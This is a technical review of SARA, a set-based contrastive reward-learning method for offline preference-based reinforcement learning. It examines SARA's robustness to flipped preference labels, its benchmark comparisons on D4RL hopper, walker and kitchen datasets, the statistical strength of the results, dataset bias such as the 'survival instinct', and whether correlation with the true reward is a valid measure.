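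Van Rooyen and colleagues also show that a linear model trained with an ordinary loss approaches the averaging solution when a strong penalty keeps its weights small. A heavily penalised Bradley-Terry model might therefore gain some of the same protection against wrong labels while keeping the pairings.

### An encoder trained on the wrong labels

The illustration takes the latent vectors as given, but SARA's encoder learns them from the same labels, including the wrong ones. Contrastive training does not automatically protect the encoder from those wrong labels. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Inclusive Theoretical Framework of Robust Supervised Contrastive Loss against Label Noise*, studied losses like SARA's for cases where labels decide which individual items should be alike.

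They show that uniform label noise splits the expected loss into two parts. For two equally common classes and a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, the first part is the loss with correct labels, which has weight $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. The rest of the weight goes to a loss that makes randomly chosen items alike, which contains no information about the classes. The first part's weight is 36 percent at a flip rate of 20 percent, and only 4 percent at a flip rate of 40 percent. For this loss, the second part varies between encoders, so noise can change which encoder is best, whereas a constant second part would do no harm.

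In practice, contrastive training was sometimes a little better than ordinary cross-entropy and sometimes worse. Cui and colleagues trained image classifiers with both losses on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. When they changed 40 percent of the labels at random, accuracy fell from 93.1 to 80.5 percent with the contrastive loss and from 92.9 to 78.9 percent with cross-entropy. When they changed 60 percent, accuracy was 61.8 percent with the contrastive loss and 72.0 percent with cross-entropy.

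Their theorem does not apply directly to SARA, which compares subsets rather than individual segments, and this difference could matter a lot. If 20 percent of labels are flipped, two segments with the same label truly belong to different classes 32 percent of the time, so training on individual segments would often pull together segments that should be apart. But if the preferred set holds 100 segments, 20 of them mislabeled, and is split into two halves of 50, neither half can be mostly mislabeled, so making the halves alike is always broadly right. With 40 mislabeled segments, one half is mostly mislabeled in only about one split in 40.

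However, reshuffling the subsets never moves a mislabelled segment out of the preferred set, so the encoder could still memorise it over thousands of epochs. Experiments are needed to find out whether training stops before that happens, both for SARA and for Bradley-Terry networks.

### What splitting the pairs throws away

Suppose labellers correctly compare a segment of quality 10 with one of quality 9, and a segment of quality 2 with one of quality 1. Splitting the pairs puts the 9 in the non-preferred set and the 2 in the preferred set, although the 9 is far better. The average quality is 6 in the preferred set and 5 in the non-preferred set. A Bradley-Terry model learns from the differences within the pairs, so the large difference in quality between the pairs does not distort what it learns.

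Random pairing solves this problem on average. The four segments can form two pairs in three ways. With correct labels, the 10 wins in all three, the 9 in two, the 2 in one and the 1 in none, so better segments are more likely to land in the preferred set. In a real dataset each segment usually appears in only one pair, so many will still land in the wrong set because they had a weak or strong opponent. The pattern becomes clear only across many segments.

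Feng, Shu and colleagues (2020), in *Pointwise Binary Classification with Pairwise Confidence Comparisons*, prove that when pairs are split to train a classifier, the winners include both good and bad items even if every comparison is correct. Their sampling rule discards a pair when the first item is bad and the second is good. If half of all items are good, one third of the winners are then bad. SARA's data include such pairs, with the second item as the winner, so one quarter of the winners are bad, as in the hopper-medium-expert example. Flipping 20 percent of the labels raises that share to 35 percent, and flipping 40 percent raises it to 45 percent.

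Feng and colleagues correct for the mixture. For example, when half of the items are good, doubling the distribution of winners and subtracting the distribution of losers gives the distribution of good items under their sampling rule. The correction requires the losers and an estimate of how common good items are. SARA does not explicitly correct for the mixture, although training the encoder to separate the two sets may reduce the effect of the overlap.

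SARA's offline experiments used labelled pairs sampled from the full datasets, so the segment each one was compared with should be roughly random. Splitting the segments into preferred and non-preferred sets would be riskier in the online loop that Christiano and colleagues used. There, clumsy segments are compared with each other early in training and skilled ones are compared with each other later, but half the segments are labelled preferred at both stages. Pooling these labels would put clumsy early winners in the preferred set and skilled late losers in the non-preferred set, as with the 2 and the 9. Methods that choose which pairs people see can cause similar problems.

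Chatbot comparisons usually share this weakness, because both answers respond to the same prompt and may be similar in quality. Sun and colleagues found that comparing answers to different prompts improved both Bradley-Terry models and classifiers. The improvement was largest over same-prompt pairs deliberately built from the two middle-ranked answers out of ten. Part of the gain probably came from better labels, since their simulated annotators make fewer errors when the answers differ more in quality.

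### Evidence from SARA's own experiments

Rajaram and colleagues suggest that the first transformer gives little weight to the parts of a wrongly labelled segment that resemble non-preferred behaviour, and that the second transformer forms a consensus from the rest. They do not report measuring these weights. Their evidence is a plot of the latent vectors, a test of the number of subsets, and a comparison with a modified method.

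The plot uses t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions and is designed to keep close neighbours together. It shows the labelled segments from hopper-medium-replay, without neutral pairs or added errors. Some segments that people preferred have a low true reward, and these form a separate cluster far from $z_p^*$. Rajaram and colleagues conclude that the encoder kept poor segments from distorting the preferred vector, although it was never given the true reward.

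However, a segment with a low true reward can be correctly labelled as preferred if it was compared with a worse one. The plot may therefore show the encoder handling split pairs rather than labelling errors. Some of the outlying segments have non-preferred labels, which fits this explanation. Distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot are also unreliable, so cosines in the original 16 dimensions would be better evidence. A more direct test would be to deliberately flip some labels and check whether the flipped segments end up near the set they belong to or the set they were put in.

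Rajaram and colleagues also varied $k$, the number of subsets into which they divide each set during training. With more subsets, each contains fewer segments, so training moves closer to comparing individual segments. On hopper-medium-replay, again without added errors, the average returns were 84.7, 85.0 and 84.5 for $k = 2$, 3 and 4, and 76.8 for $k = 16$.

The lower return at $k = 16$ is weak evidence that large sets help. The standard deviation at that setting was 18.9 over eight runs, so the drop of 7.9 points could be due to chance. Each subset also held at least 31 segments, because the dataset has 500 pairs. Even if 20 percent of the labels were wrong, a random group of 31 would contain a wrong majority only about once in 10,000. If the drop is real, it probably has another cause, such as the different number of vectors in the loss.

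The most informative test is a comparison with a method that Rajaram and colleagues call BT Contrastive. BT Contrastive first trains an encoder of the same size to contrast individual segments instead of subsets, then fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to the resulting latent vectors using the original pairs. The table gives the average normalised returns over eight runs.

| Dataset | SARA, 10% / 20% / 40% added errors | BT Contrastive, 10% / 20% / 40% added errors |
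|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 83.7 / 82.9 / 65.8 | 65.2 / 64.2 / 60.0 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 85.0 / 85.2 / 83.4 | 80.7 / 86.9 / 79.9 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 78.2 / 76.3 / 68.3 | 66.1 / 57.2 / 64.9 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 108.7 / 108.4 / 109.0 | 109.5 / 109.3 / 107.9 |

SARA did much better on the two replay datasets at added error rates of 10 and 20 percent. On hopper-medium-replay at 20 percent, its results varied far less, with a standard deviation of 5.8 against 22.0. On the two expert datasets the methods performed similarly, and BT Contrastive did slightly better on hopper-medium-expert at 20 percent. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that the many expert trajectories in that dataset may explain the exception.

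They take the comparison as confirmation that encoding whole sets is the key to SARA's robustness. But BT Contrastive both encodes individuals instead of sets and replaces SARA's similarity reward with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the pairings. Either change could have lowered the returns.

The table is also better evidence of overall performance than of resistance to errors. On hopper-medium-replay, BT Contrastive lost 5 points and SARA lost 18 as added errors rose from 10 to 40 percent. But BT Contrastive was already far behind at 10 percent, and without results at 0 percent we cannot tell whether wrong labels caused the gap or the method is just worse on this dataset. Two more variants would help: a similarity reward from an encoder trained on individual segments, and a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to the vectors of an encoder trained on sets. Running all four methods with and without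 added errors would show whether the sets or the similarity reward make the difference, and whether that difference grows as more labels are wrong.

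## Does the similarity reward train better policies when labels are wrong?

On average, the similarity reward trains better policies once about a fifth of the labels are wrong. In the main experiment by Rajaram and colleagues, policies trained with SARA's similarity reward scored as well with 20 percent of the labels flipped as with none, while policies trained with the Preference Transformer's reward scored ten points lower. Most of the resulting gap comes from one robot, the hopper. On some of the other tasks, a policy can score well by copying the recorded data, so its score is weak evidence about the reward.

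### The main comparison

The experiment uses six D4RL datasets, two each for the hopper, walker and kitchen environments. Rajaram and colleagues flipped 0, 10, 20 or 40 percent of the non-neutral human labels and trained each method with eight random seeds.

The experiments compare SARA with three baselines. The first is the Preference Transformer, and the second is the same model with a denoising step that ignores the pairs it fits worst. Both pass their rewards to IQL with the same settings as SARA, so any difference in score comes from the reward. The third is DPPO, which trains policies differently, and this also affects its scores.

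Rajaram and colleagues ran ten test episodes every five epochs and scored them with the true reward. They averaged the scores over the latest eight rounds of tests, then over the eight seeds, and reported the highest value this average reached during training. This is stricter than picking the best moment of each run separately. It still uses the true reward to decide when to stop, which would be impossible with only preference labels, but every method has the same advantage.

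The table gives the mean normalised return over the six tasks.

| Method | No labels flipped | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARA | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.7 | 70.7 |
| Preference Transformer | 76.8 | 77.0 | 67.0 | 61.2 |
| Preference Transformer with denoising | 75.4 | 73.5 | 71.3 | 64.4 |
| DPPO | 69.5 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 51.7 |

SARA leads the plain Preference Transformer by one point when up to 10 percent of labels are flipped. The lead grows to almost 11 points at 20 percent and is still more than 9 at 40 percent, though SARA's score has also dropped by 7 points by then. Denoising lowers the Preference Transformer's score when few labels are wrong and raises it when many are. With 20 percent of labels flipped, it closes about 40 percent of the gap to SARA.

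The total error rates are unknown, because the flips come on top of any human errors.

### Most of the gap comes from the hopper

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Each cell below gives the score with no labels flipped, then the score with 20 percent flipped. The "true reward" column gives scores for IQL trained on the simulator's own reward.

| Dataset | True reward | SARA | Preference Transformer | With denoising | DPPO |
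|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 92.3 | 84.7 → 82.9 | 74.5 → 49.8 | 80.2 → 62.9 | 69.0 → 68.7 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 80.8 | 80.5 → 85.2 | 89.6 → 68.1 | 71.3 → 79.0 | 108.1 → 28.9 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 77.5 | 78.2 → 76.3 | 74.4 → 71.7 | 75.7 → 74.4 | 47.2 → 41.0 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 107.6 | 108.4 → 108.4 | 109.7 → 109.4 | 110.0 → 109.5 | 108.7 → 108.8 |
| kitchen-partial | 44.9 | 64.8 → 64.2 | 59.5 → 58.6 | 61.7 → 60.6 | 40.4 → 38.4 |
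| kitchen-mixed | 54.0 | 50.5 → 49.0 | 53.3 → 44.7 | 53.5 → 41.6 | 43.6 → 46.1 |

With 20 percent of labels flipped, SARA scores highest on five of the six tasks. It scores lowest on walker2d-medium-expert, but all four methods are within about a point of each other there. The two hopper datasets account for 79 percent of SARA's total lead over the Preference Transformer at this flip rate.

With no labels flipped, SARA and the Preference Transformer each score highest on three tasks. SARA's worst result is on hopper-medium-expert, where it scores 80.5 and DPPO scores 108.1. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that DPPO does well there by matching the many expert trajectories in the data.

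DPPO's score on that dataset then falls by 73 percent, to 28.9. The paper's statement that baselines fluctuate by up to 73 percent when labels become noisy is based on this one result. The dataset has 100 labelled pairs, 28 of them neutral, so flipping 20 percent of the rest changes only about 14 labels. The Preference Transformer's largest drop at that flip rate is 33 percent, on hopper-medium-replay.

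The same collapse also inflates the average improvement reported in the first version of the paper, which is 31 percent over the baselines for SARA at a flip rate of 20 percent. That figure is the average of 18 ratios, one for each baseline on each task. The average improvement is 19 percent over the Preference Transformer, 11 percent over the version with denoising and 62 percent over DPPO. Without the ratio for DPPO on hopper-medium-expert, the overall average falls from 31 to 21 percent.

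### How certain are the differences?

The scores vary widely. On hopper-medium-expert with no labels flipped, SARA's scores average 80.5 with a standard deviation of 48.1. The standard deviation combines variation among test episodes within a training run and variation among the eight runs. Only the variation among runs shows how much the average might change if someone repeated the experiment.

The published standard deviations still limit that uncertainty. In the worst case, all the variation comes from differences between runs, and the standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{8}$. For hopper-medium-replay at 20 percent, the standard error is therefore at most 2.1 points for SARA and 9.1 for the Preference Transformer. The gap of 33 points is at least 3.5 times the combined standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On hopper-medium-expert, the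 gap is 17 points and the combined standard error could be as high as 14. On the other four tasks, the gaps are smaller than the largest possible standard error. These gaps may still be real, but the published numbers are not enough to establish that task by task.

Some scores also rise when more labels are wrong. With 20 percent of labels flipped, the denoised Preference Transformer gains 8 points on hopper-medium-expert and SARA gains 5. Wrong labels probably did not help, so chance can produce changes of this size on this dataset. If all eight runs of a method used the same randomly flipped labels, the standard deviations would not include variation due to the choice of labels.

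To test the overall pattern, Rajaram and colleagues pooled the 24 comparisons from the six tasks and four flip rates. SARA beat the Preference Transformer in 16 and lost in 8. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the larger ones tend to favour one method, gave $p = 0.0065$. A result this lopsided would be rare if neither method were better.

This result depends on the size of the wins. A test that counted only wins and losses would give a two-sided $p$ of 0.15 for 16 wins in 24 comparisons.

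A more serious problem is that the test assumes 24 independent comparisons, but each task appears four times. If the Preference Transformer does poorly on hopper-medium-replay for reasons unrelated to label errors, that can count in SARA's favour at every flip rate. The comparisons also share the same original labels and recorded data. Six tasks provide at most six independent differences. With six differences, a two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot give a $p$ below 0.03, even if all of them favour SARA. At a flip rate of 20 percent, it gives 0.06. The evidence for SARA is therefore strong on one task but only suggestive across the six.

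### Large swings without any flipped labels

Rajaram and colleagues also trained the methods on labels from a script that always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. These labels contain no errors by the standard used to score the policies, so they should be at least as good as the human labels.

The Preference Transformer averaged only 67.3 over the six tasks with the script's labels, almost the same as its average with 20 percent of the human labels flipped. On hopper-medium-replay it scored 38.4, below the 49.8 it scored with flipped labels. When Rajaram and colleagues kept the human labels and removed the neutral pairs, the Preference Transformer scored 86.7 on the same dataset.

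Wrong labels cannot explain why results ranged from 38.4 to 86.7 on label sets with no added errors. The script's forced choices on near-ties may have contributed, but removing the neutral pairs did no harm. A model trained on 500 pairs may be sensitive to which labels it gets, and this could also explain some of the fall from 74.5 to 49.8.

The starting point of 74.5 is also low compared with the 84.5 that Kim and colleagues reported, which would tie with SARA. They may have scored their policies differently, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable.

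SARA's scores varied much less. Its six-task average was 79.2 with the script's labels, 78.0 without neutral pairs and 77.8 with the original human labels. On hopper-medium-replay, it scored between 82.9 and 87.4 across these label sets and the one with 20 percent of labels flipped. However, it scored 12 points below the Preference Transformer on kitchen-partial with the script's labels. These results support the claim that SARA depends less on the particular labels, but they make it harder to say how much of its advantage is specific to wrong labels.

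### The pen and the borrowed preferences

Rajaram and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on the two pen datasets but left them out of the main averages. DPPO did worse than the other methods on pen-human, but average scores were otherwise similar. Scores for individual episodes ranged from slightly below 0 to 179, apparently depending on where the pen started. Even with the true reward, the average scores were 85 and 81, with standard deviations of about 62. With that much variation, only very large differences between rewards would be detectable.

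The scores on walker2d-medium-replay also strengthen the doubt about whether preferences transfer from hopper to walker, because they barely differ from one reward to another. With human or scripted labels, and whether none or 20 percent of the labels were flipped, every reward that Rajaram and colleagues passed to IQL produced an average score between 71.7 and 78.2.

### Training with no reward at all

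Training a policy with a useless reward is a direct way to test whether a dataset can be used to tell a good reward from a bad one. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) did this for 17 D4RL datasets in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They replaced every recorded reward with zero, or with the dataset's average reward, and trained policies with several offline algorithms. Their published table covers advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to better returns than expected.

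They summarised the damage as a percentage,

$$\text{degradation} = \frac{\max(G - B,\ 0)}{G - W} \times 100,$$

where $G$ is the return with the true reward, and $B$ and $W$ are the best and worst returns among the alternatives. The alternatives are the zero reward, the constant reward and what appears to be a policy that acts at random. Zero percent means that at least one useless reward worked as well as the true one.

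| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 0% |
| hopper-medium-expert | 623 | 616 | 587 | 1.2% |
| kitchen-partial | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0% |
| kitchen-mixed | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 16.7% |

The last row is inconsistent, because a constant reward that beats the true one should give a degradation of zero. Shin and colleagues did not test the walker. They concluded that many D4RL datasets are unsuitable for comparing learned rewards, and used only those with a degradation of about 20 percent or more in their main experiments. None of the four datasets in the table qualified.

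These results apply only partly to SARA's experiments, because AWR did poorly on the hopper even with the true reward. It scored 1,046 points on hopper-medium-replay, about what the robot gets by standing still, so a useless reward could not lower its score much. IQL, by contrast, got 92 percent of the way from random to expert behaviour on the same dataset in the runs by Rajaram and colleagues.

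The reasons why useless rewards can work apply to IQL. If every reward is zero, both of its value functions can settle at zero. No action then looks better than any other, so the policy imitates all the recorded actions equally, which is enough to perform well when the dataset is full of expert behaviour.

A robot can learn to stay upright from a constant reward if episodes end when it falls. Suppose every step earns 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. A hopper that stays upright indefinitely has a value of 100, while one that will fall after ten more steps has a value of 9.6. Actions that keep the robot upright therefore have much higher values, although the reward contains no information about hopping. Since neither SARA nor a Bradley-Terry model fixes the zero point of its rewards, a learned reward could do well or badly on the hopper and the walker partly because of its average level.

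### The survival instinct

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that some policies do well even when the reward is the opposite of the true one. They trained about 16,000 agents with the true reward, a zero reward, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward multiplied by −1.

Their clearest example is the hopper-medium dataset, which SARA's experiments do not include. ATAC, a deliberately cautious offline algorithm, scored 84.8 with the true reward, 94.0 with all-zero rewards, 92.3 with random rewards and 91.5 with the negated reward. Maximising the negated reward should make the robot fall over or move backwards, yet the robot hopped forwards better than it did with the true reward.

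Li and colleagues explain this by cautious learning and biased data. Many offline algorithms assign low values to whatever lies outside the recorded data. If every recorded step has a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 0.99, staying in familiar situations forever is worth −100. If the algorithm assigns −200 to anything unfamiliar, the agent still learns to stay in situations the data covers. Li and colleagues call this tendency the survival instinct.

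They show that a sufficiently cautious algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even if nobody wrote the constraint into it:

$$\max_\pi\, V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c(\pi) \le 0.$$

$V_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the discounted return of policy $\pi$ under the possibly wrong reward $\tilde r$. The function $c$ equals 1 for state-action pairs that never occur in the data and 0 for the rest, so $V_c(\pi) \le 0$ means that the policy only visits pairs that occur in the data. Training with $\tilde r$ can only select a policy that satisfies this constraint, so if all such policies are good, the selected policy is good even under the worst reward.

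Whether staying within the data produces a good policy depends on how people collected the data. A hopper's recording stops when it falls, so in many of the datasets the long recordings are also the ones with high returns. An agent that stays within the data for as long as possible follows the long recordings and therefore hops well. Data quality can have the same effect. If an expert produced all of the data, staying within it means behaving like an expert.

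The replay datasets have less of this bias because their varied recordings include many ways of staying upright. Li and colleagues found that policies generally needed the true reward to do well on these datasets.

IQL has no explicit safeguard against unfamiliar situations, and wrong rewards harmed it more often. The table shows how many steps, out of a maximum of 1,000, its policies kept the robot upright on the four hopper and walker datasets that Rajaram and colleagues used.

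| Dataset | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated | True reward, falls removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 599 | 223 | 22 | 88 | 101 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 980 | 535 | 581 | 883 | 735 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 660 | 314 | 211 | 120 | 42 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 1,000 | 989 | 809 | 857 | 334 |

The true reward does much better than the wrong ones on both replay datasets when its training data includes the steps in which the robot falls. Li and colleagues removed those steps before training with wrong rewards, so the fair comparison is with the last column, where they also removed them for the true reward. Without those steps, the hopper trained with the true reward on the replay data stayed up for 101 steps instead of 599, and its normalised score dropped from 61.0 to 6.1. Li and colleagues suspect that IQL's value estimates become unstable without recorded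 endings. In the fair comparison, every wrong reward kept the robot up longer than the true one did on both walker datasets.

The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of the reward on IQL. Rajaram and colleagues trained on the full datasets, where falls end episodes, so their policies could learn from falls in a way that the policies trained with wrong rewards could not. Li and colleagues also used true scores to choose IQL's settings separately for each dataset and reward, which somewhat improves the results in every column.

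The zero-reward column confirms that IQL without a reward mostly imitates. On three of the four datasets, its episodes were within about 1 percent of the length that Li and colleagues obtained by plain imitation. The exception is hopper-medium-replay, where episodes under imitation lasted 345 steps. On walker2d-medium-expert, the imitating robot stayed up for nearly the whole episode, so it is unsurprising that all four preference methods tie there.

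### What do falling scores show?

The reward seems to matter to some extent. As the flip rate rose to 40 percent, the Preference Transformer's average score fell from 76.8 to 61.2, while the recorded data and IQL settings stayed the same. Its scores vary between label sets, but probably not enough to explain a fall that large. The failure of Kim and colleagues' plain reward model on hopper-medium-replay also suggests that the reward matters.

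This strengthens the evidence for SARA, because its largest and most certain advantage is on hopper-medium-replay, and replay data should be the most sensitive to the reward. The true reward also beats all the learned ones on this dataset, as we would expect if better rewards give better policies.

The scores are still suspiciously high when 40 percent of the labels are flipped. By the rule of thumb for uniform noise, 100 labels with that many errors are about as informative as four clean ones, yet the Preference Transformer kept 80 percent of its original score and SARA kept 91 percent. Much of both scores probably comes from the recorded behaviour and IQL's tendency to imitate it, with the labels contributing the rest.

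A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean the reward is more accurate. A reward model that has memorised wrong labels may strongly reward bad behaviour, whereas a reward that varies little might let the policy imitate the data and stay upright. SARA could therefore score higher because its reward misleads the policy less, without having recovered more of the labellers' criterion. Running IQL on the same datasets with a constant reward, and with SARA trained on shuffled labels, would distinguish between these explanations.

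On Kitchen-partial, SARA's policies scored 64.8 without flipped labels, while policies trained on the true reward scored only 44.9. The two versions of the Preference Transformer also beat the true reward, by about 15 points or more. Part of the difference may be luck, since the true-reward runs had a standard deviation of 31. Shin and colleagues saw something similar on another kitchen dataset and suggested that the learned reward was better shaped than the true one. A reward that gives guidance throughout a task can be easier to learn from than one given only for finished steps, even when it describes the goal less exactly.

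Policies trained on the true reward average 76.2 over all six tasks. SARA exceeds that average with up to 20 percent of labels flipped, and the Preference Transformer exceeds it with up to 10 percent. Above 76.2, a higher average cannot mean that a learned reward is closer to the true one, because the true reward scores lower.

### Benchmarks designed for learned rewards

One remedy is to ask for behaviour that the recorded data do not contain. Shin and colleagues built several such tasks for OPRL, their pair-selection method. In one, the data show a ball rolling between random points in a maze, and a person wants it to circle the maze counterclockwise. No recording contains a complete circuit, so a policy has to join pieces of different recordings, and it can learn which pieces to use only from the preferences.

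Another task uses a pole hinged to a moving cart, with 1,000 recordings of random movements. The pole was balanced and in view for an average of 23 out of 200 steps in the recordings, and for 111 steps after training on preferences for balancing. When the preferences instead favoured spinning the pole counterclockwise, the time spent spinning that way rose from 72 to 190 steps. Because the same recordings led to different skills, the difference must have come from the learned reward. Six participants in a small study also taught the spinning behaviour with their own labels.

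*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) introduced a new dataset in response to the survival instinct. Its simulated tasks come from Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects, and the DeepMind Control Suite. Existing preference methods failed to learn many of these tasks even with a large number of labels, so a good score is harder to reach by accident than on the D4RL datasets.

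Their own method, LiRE, did better on most tasks by collecting comparisons differently. It keeps a ranked list of segments and places each new one by binary search. The labeller first compares the new segment with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Ranking 100 segments takes at most 573 answers and yields 4,950 ordered pairs, on which LiRE trains a reward model. The list also gives some indication of how strong preferences are, because segments far apart in it probably differ more than neighbours do.

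One wrong answer can misorder many pairs in such a list. Suppose a new segment is better than all 15 segments already ranked, but the labeller gets the first comparison wrong. The search then continues in the lower half, and the new segment ends up below eight segments it should rank above, which produces eight wrong pairs. Choi and colleagues nevertheless report that LiRE tolerates noisy answers, which makes it a useful baseline for SARA on tasks where the reward matters.

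Using Meta-World does not by itself solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained policies on 15 of its tasks and found that cautious algorithms with wrong rewards generally did as well as plain imitation or better. In their version, an episode ended as soon as the arm succeeded, and the data marked the final state as one where the agent could stay forever, which made success look like a form of survival. In the original version, all recordings last 500 steps, which removes this bias.

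They propose measuring the bias of a dataset before using it as a benchmark:

$$\text{estimated bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max\left(J^* - \min(J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{random}}, J_{\text{negated}}),\ 0\right)},$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable return and the other terms are the true returns of policies trained with the three wrong rewards. Taking 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give 11.8 for hopper-medium and 1.9 for hopper-medium-replay. IQL's results for hopper-medium-replay give 1.02. A value near 1 means that at least one wrong reward produced a nearly worthless policy.

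Since the value depends on the algorithm, an experiment on learned rewards needs the value for the algorithm it uses. The value also reflects only the most harmful wrong reward. On halfcheetah-medium-expert, a dataset for a running robot, an algorithm called CQL scored 75 with the true reward, 81 with every reward set to zero and 42 with the negated reward. By this measure, the dataset would be fairly sensitive to the reward, although a policy trained on it does well without one.

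## How well does correlation with the true reward measure agreement with a hidden criterion?

Correlation with the true reward shows whether a learned reward has captured something about the task, but it is a weak measure of agreement with the labellers' criterion. SARA's rewards correlate with the true reward better than those of competing methods on all six main datasets and at every flip rate. However, a higher correlation often does not produce a better policy, and a reward that favours exactly the right behaviour can have a correlation of −1 with the true reward.

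The return of a trained policy is not a complete test of a reward either. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a policy can do badly because the training algorithm failed to optimise a good reward, or do well despite a bad reward because the reward's mistakes didn't affect its behaviour in the test. Suppose a user ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, but the agent has learned the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, which the user likes least. Examining the reward itself could reveal the mistake in advance.

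### The measure and the argument for it

Rajaram and colleagues use the learned reward to score every transition, meaning every recorded step, in the full offline dataset. They then compare these scores with the withheld true rewards:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (\hat r_i - \operatorname{mean}\hat r)(r_i - \operatorname{mean} r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat r_i - \operatorname{mean}\hat r)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i - \operatorname{mean} r)^2}},$$

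where $\hat r_i$ is the learned reward for step $i$ and $r_i$ is the true one. This Pearson correlation is 1 if the two rewards lie on a rising straight line, −1 if the line falls, and near 0 if there is no linear relation. Adding a constant to the learned reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, changes nothing. That is convenient here because SARA's cosines and the Preference Transformer's rewards have no common scale. DPPO outputs no reward, so it has no correlation to report.

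A learned reward cannot be compared directly with the hidden criterion, but the labellers' instructions resemble the simulator's true reward. For the hopper, both favour moving right and staying stable. Rajaram and colleagues conclude that correlation with the true reward can be used as a proxy for agreement with the criterion.

However, the labellers may not have judged that way. Rajaram and colleagues note in their supplement that human labels and true rewards often disagree, and on the pen datasets the labels contradict the true reward in more than half of the comparisons. Suppose the labellers' criterion, written as a reward for each step, has a correlation of 0.6 with the simulator's reward. A method that recovered the criterion perfectly would then score 0.6. Another method could score higher if its errors in learning the criterion happened to bring it closer to the simulator's reward.

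### SARA's correlations

Each cell below gives the average correlation over eight training runs with 0, 10, 20 and 40 percent of the non-neutral labels flipped.

| Dataset | Preference Transformer | With denoising | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 0.04 / 0.08 / 0.03 / −0.04 | 0.08 / 0.06 / 0.04 / −0.03 | 0.39 / 0.19 / 0.36 / 0.02 |
| hopper-medium-expert | −0.09 / −0.01 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.14 / 0.16 / 0.02 / 0.06 | 0.55 / 0.28 / 0.14 / 0.13 |
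| walker2d-medium-replay | 0.34 / 0.27 / 0.19 / 0.04 | 0.50 / 0.36 / 0.36 / 0.12 | 0.73 / 0.70 / 0.56 / 0.32 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 0.50 / 0.33 / 0.11 / −0.14 | 0.73 / 0.65 / 0.48 / −0.09 | 0.84 / 0.86 / 0.81 / 0.51 |
| kitchen-partial | 0.22 / 0.07 / −0.10 / −0.15 | 0.13 / −0.01 / −0.15 / −0.18 | 0.39 / 0.36 / 0.30 / 0.22 |
| kitchen-mixed | 0.01 / −0.26 / −0.26 / −0.24 | −0.10 / −0.34 / −0.44 / −0.49 | 0.06 / −0.14 / 0.03 / 0.02 |
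| Average | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.01 / −0.08 | 0.25 / 0.15 / 0.05 / −0.10 | 0.49 / 0.38 / 0.37 / 0.20 |

SARA has the highest average in all 24 comparisons. On walker2d-medium-expert with 20 percent of labels flipped, its correlation is 0.81 and the Preference Transformer's is 0.11. Averaged over the datasets, SARA does slightly better with 40 percent of labels flipped than the Preference Transformer does with none. Some benchmarks produce good policies even from useless rewards, but that cannot have inflated these results because they involve no policy training.

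SARA's correlations are less stable than its returns. When Rajaram and colleagues flipped 20 percent of the labels, the average correlation fell by about a quarter, while the average return barely changed. On kitchen-mixed, the correlation is close to zero or negative at every flip rate. On hopper-medium-replay, it is 0.39 without flips, so a straight-line fit to SARA's reward accounts for only 15 percent of the variance in the true reward. The correlation there was also higher with 20 percent of labels flipped than with 10 percent. That difference is about five times its standard error across training runs, so it may be due to which labels were flipped rather than to variation between runs.

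The correlation also varies between training runs. On hopper-medium-expert with 20 percent of labels flipped, SARA's correlation averages 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.55. If all eight runs had correlations between 0 and 1, the standard deviation could not exceed 0.37 with that average, so at least one run must have had a negative correlation. Yet SARA's average return at that flip rate, 85.2, was its highest on the dataset.

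### Correlation beside return

The next table sets correlation beside return, with the correlation first in each cell.

| Dataset and share of labels flipped | Preference Transformer | With denoising | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-expert, 0% | −0.09, 89.6 | 0.14, 71.3 | 0.55, 80.5 |
| walker2d-medium-expert, 20% | 0.11, 109.4 | 0.48, 109.5 | 0.81, 108.4 |
| kitchen-mixed, 40% | −0.24, 49.5 | −0.49, 46.4 | 0.02, 42.7 |

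On hopper-medium-expert, the Preference Transformer's reward is almost linearly uncorrelated with the true reward, but the policy trained on it was the best of these policies. On the walker dataset, the correlations range from 0.11 to 0.81, while the returns differ by about one point. On kitchen-mixed, the policy trained on the reward with the highest correlation was the worst.

I chose these rows for their contrast, so a count over all the results is fairer.

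Between the two versions of the Preference Transformer, the one with the higher correlation also had the higher return in 13 of 24 comparisons, about what chance would give. SARA always had the higher correlation, and it beat the plain version on return in 16 of 24 comparisons and the denoised version in 18. Those wins could be due to other differences between SARA's rewards and the Preference Transformer's, rather than to the higher correlation.

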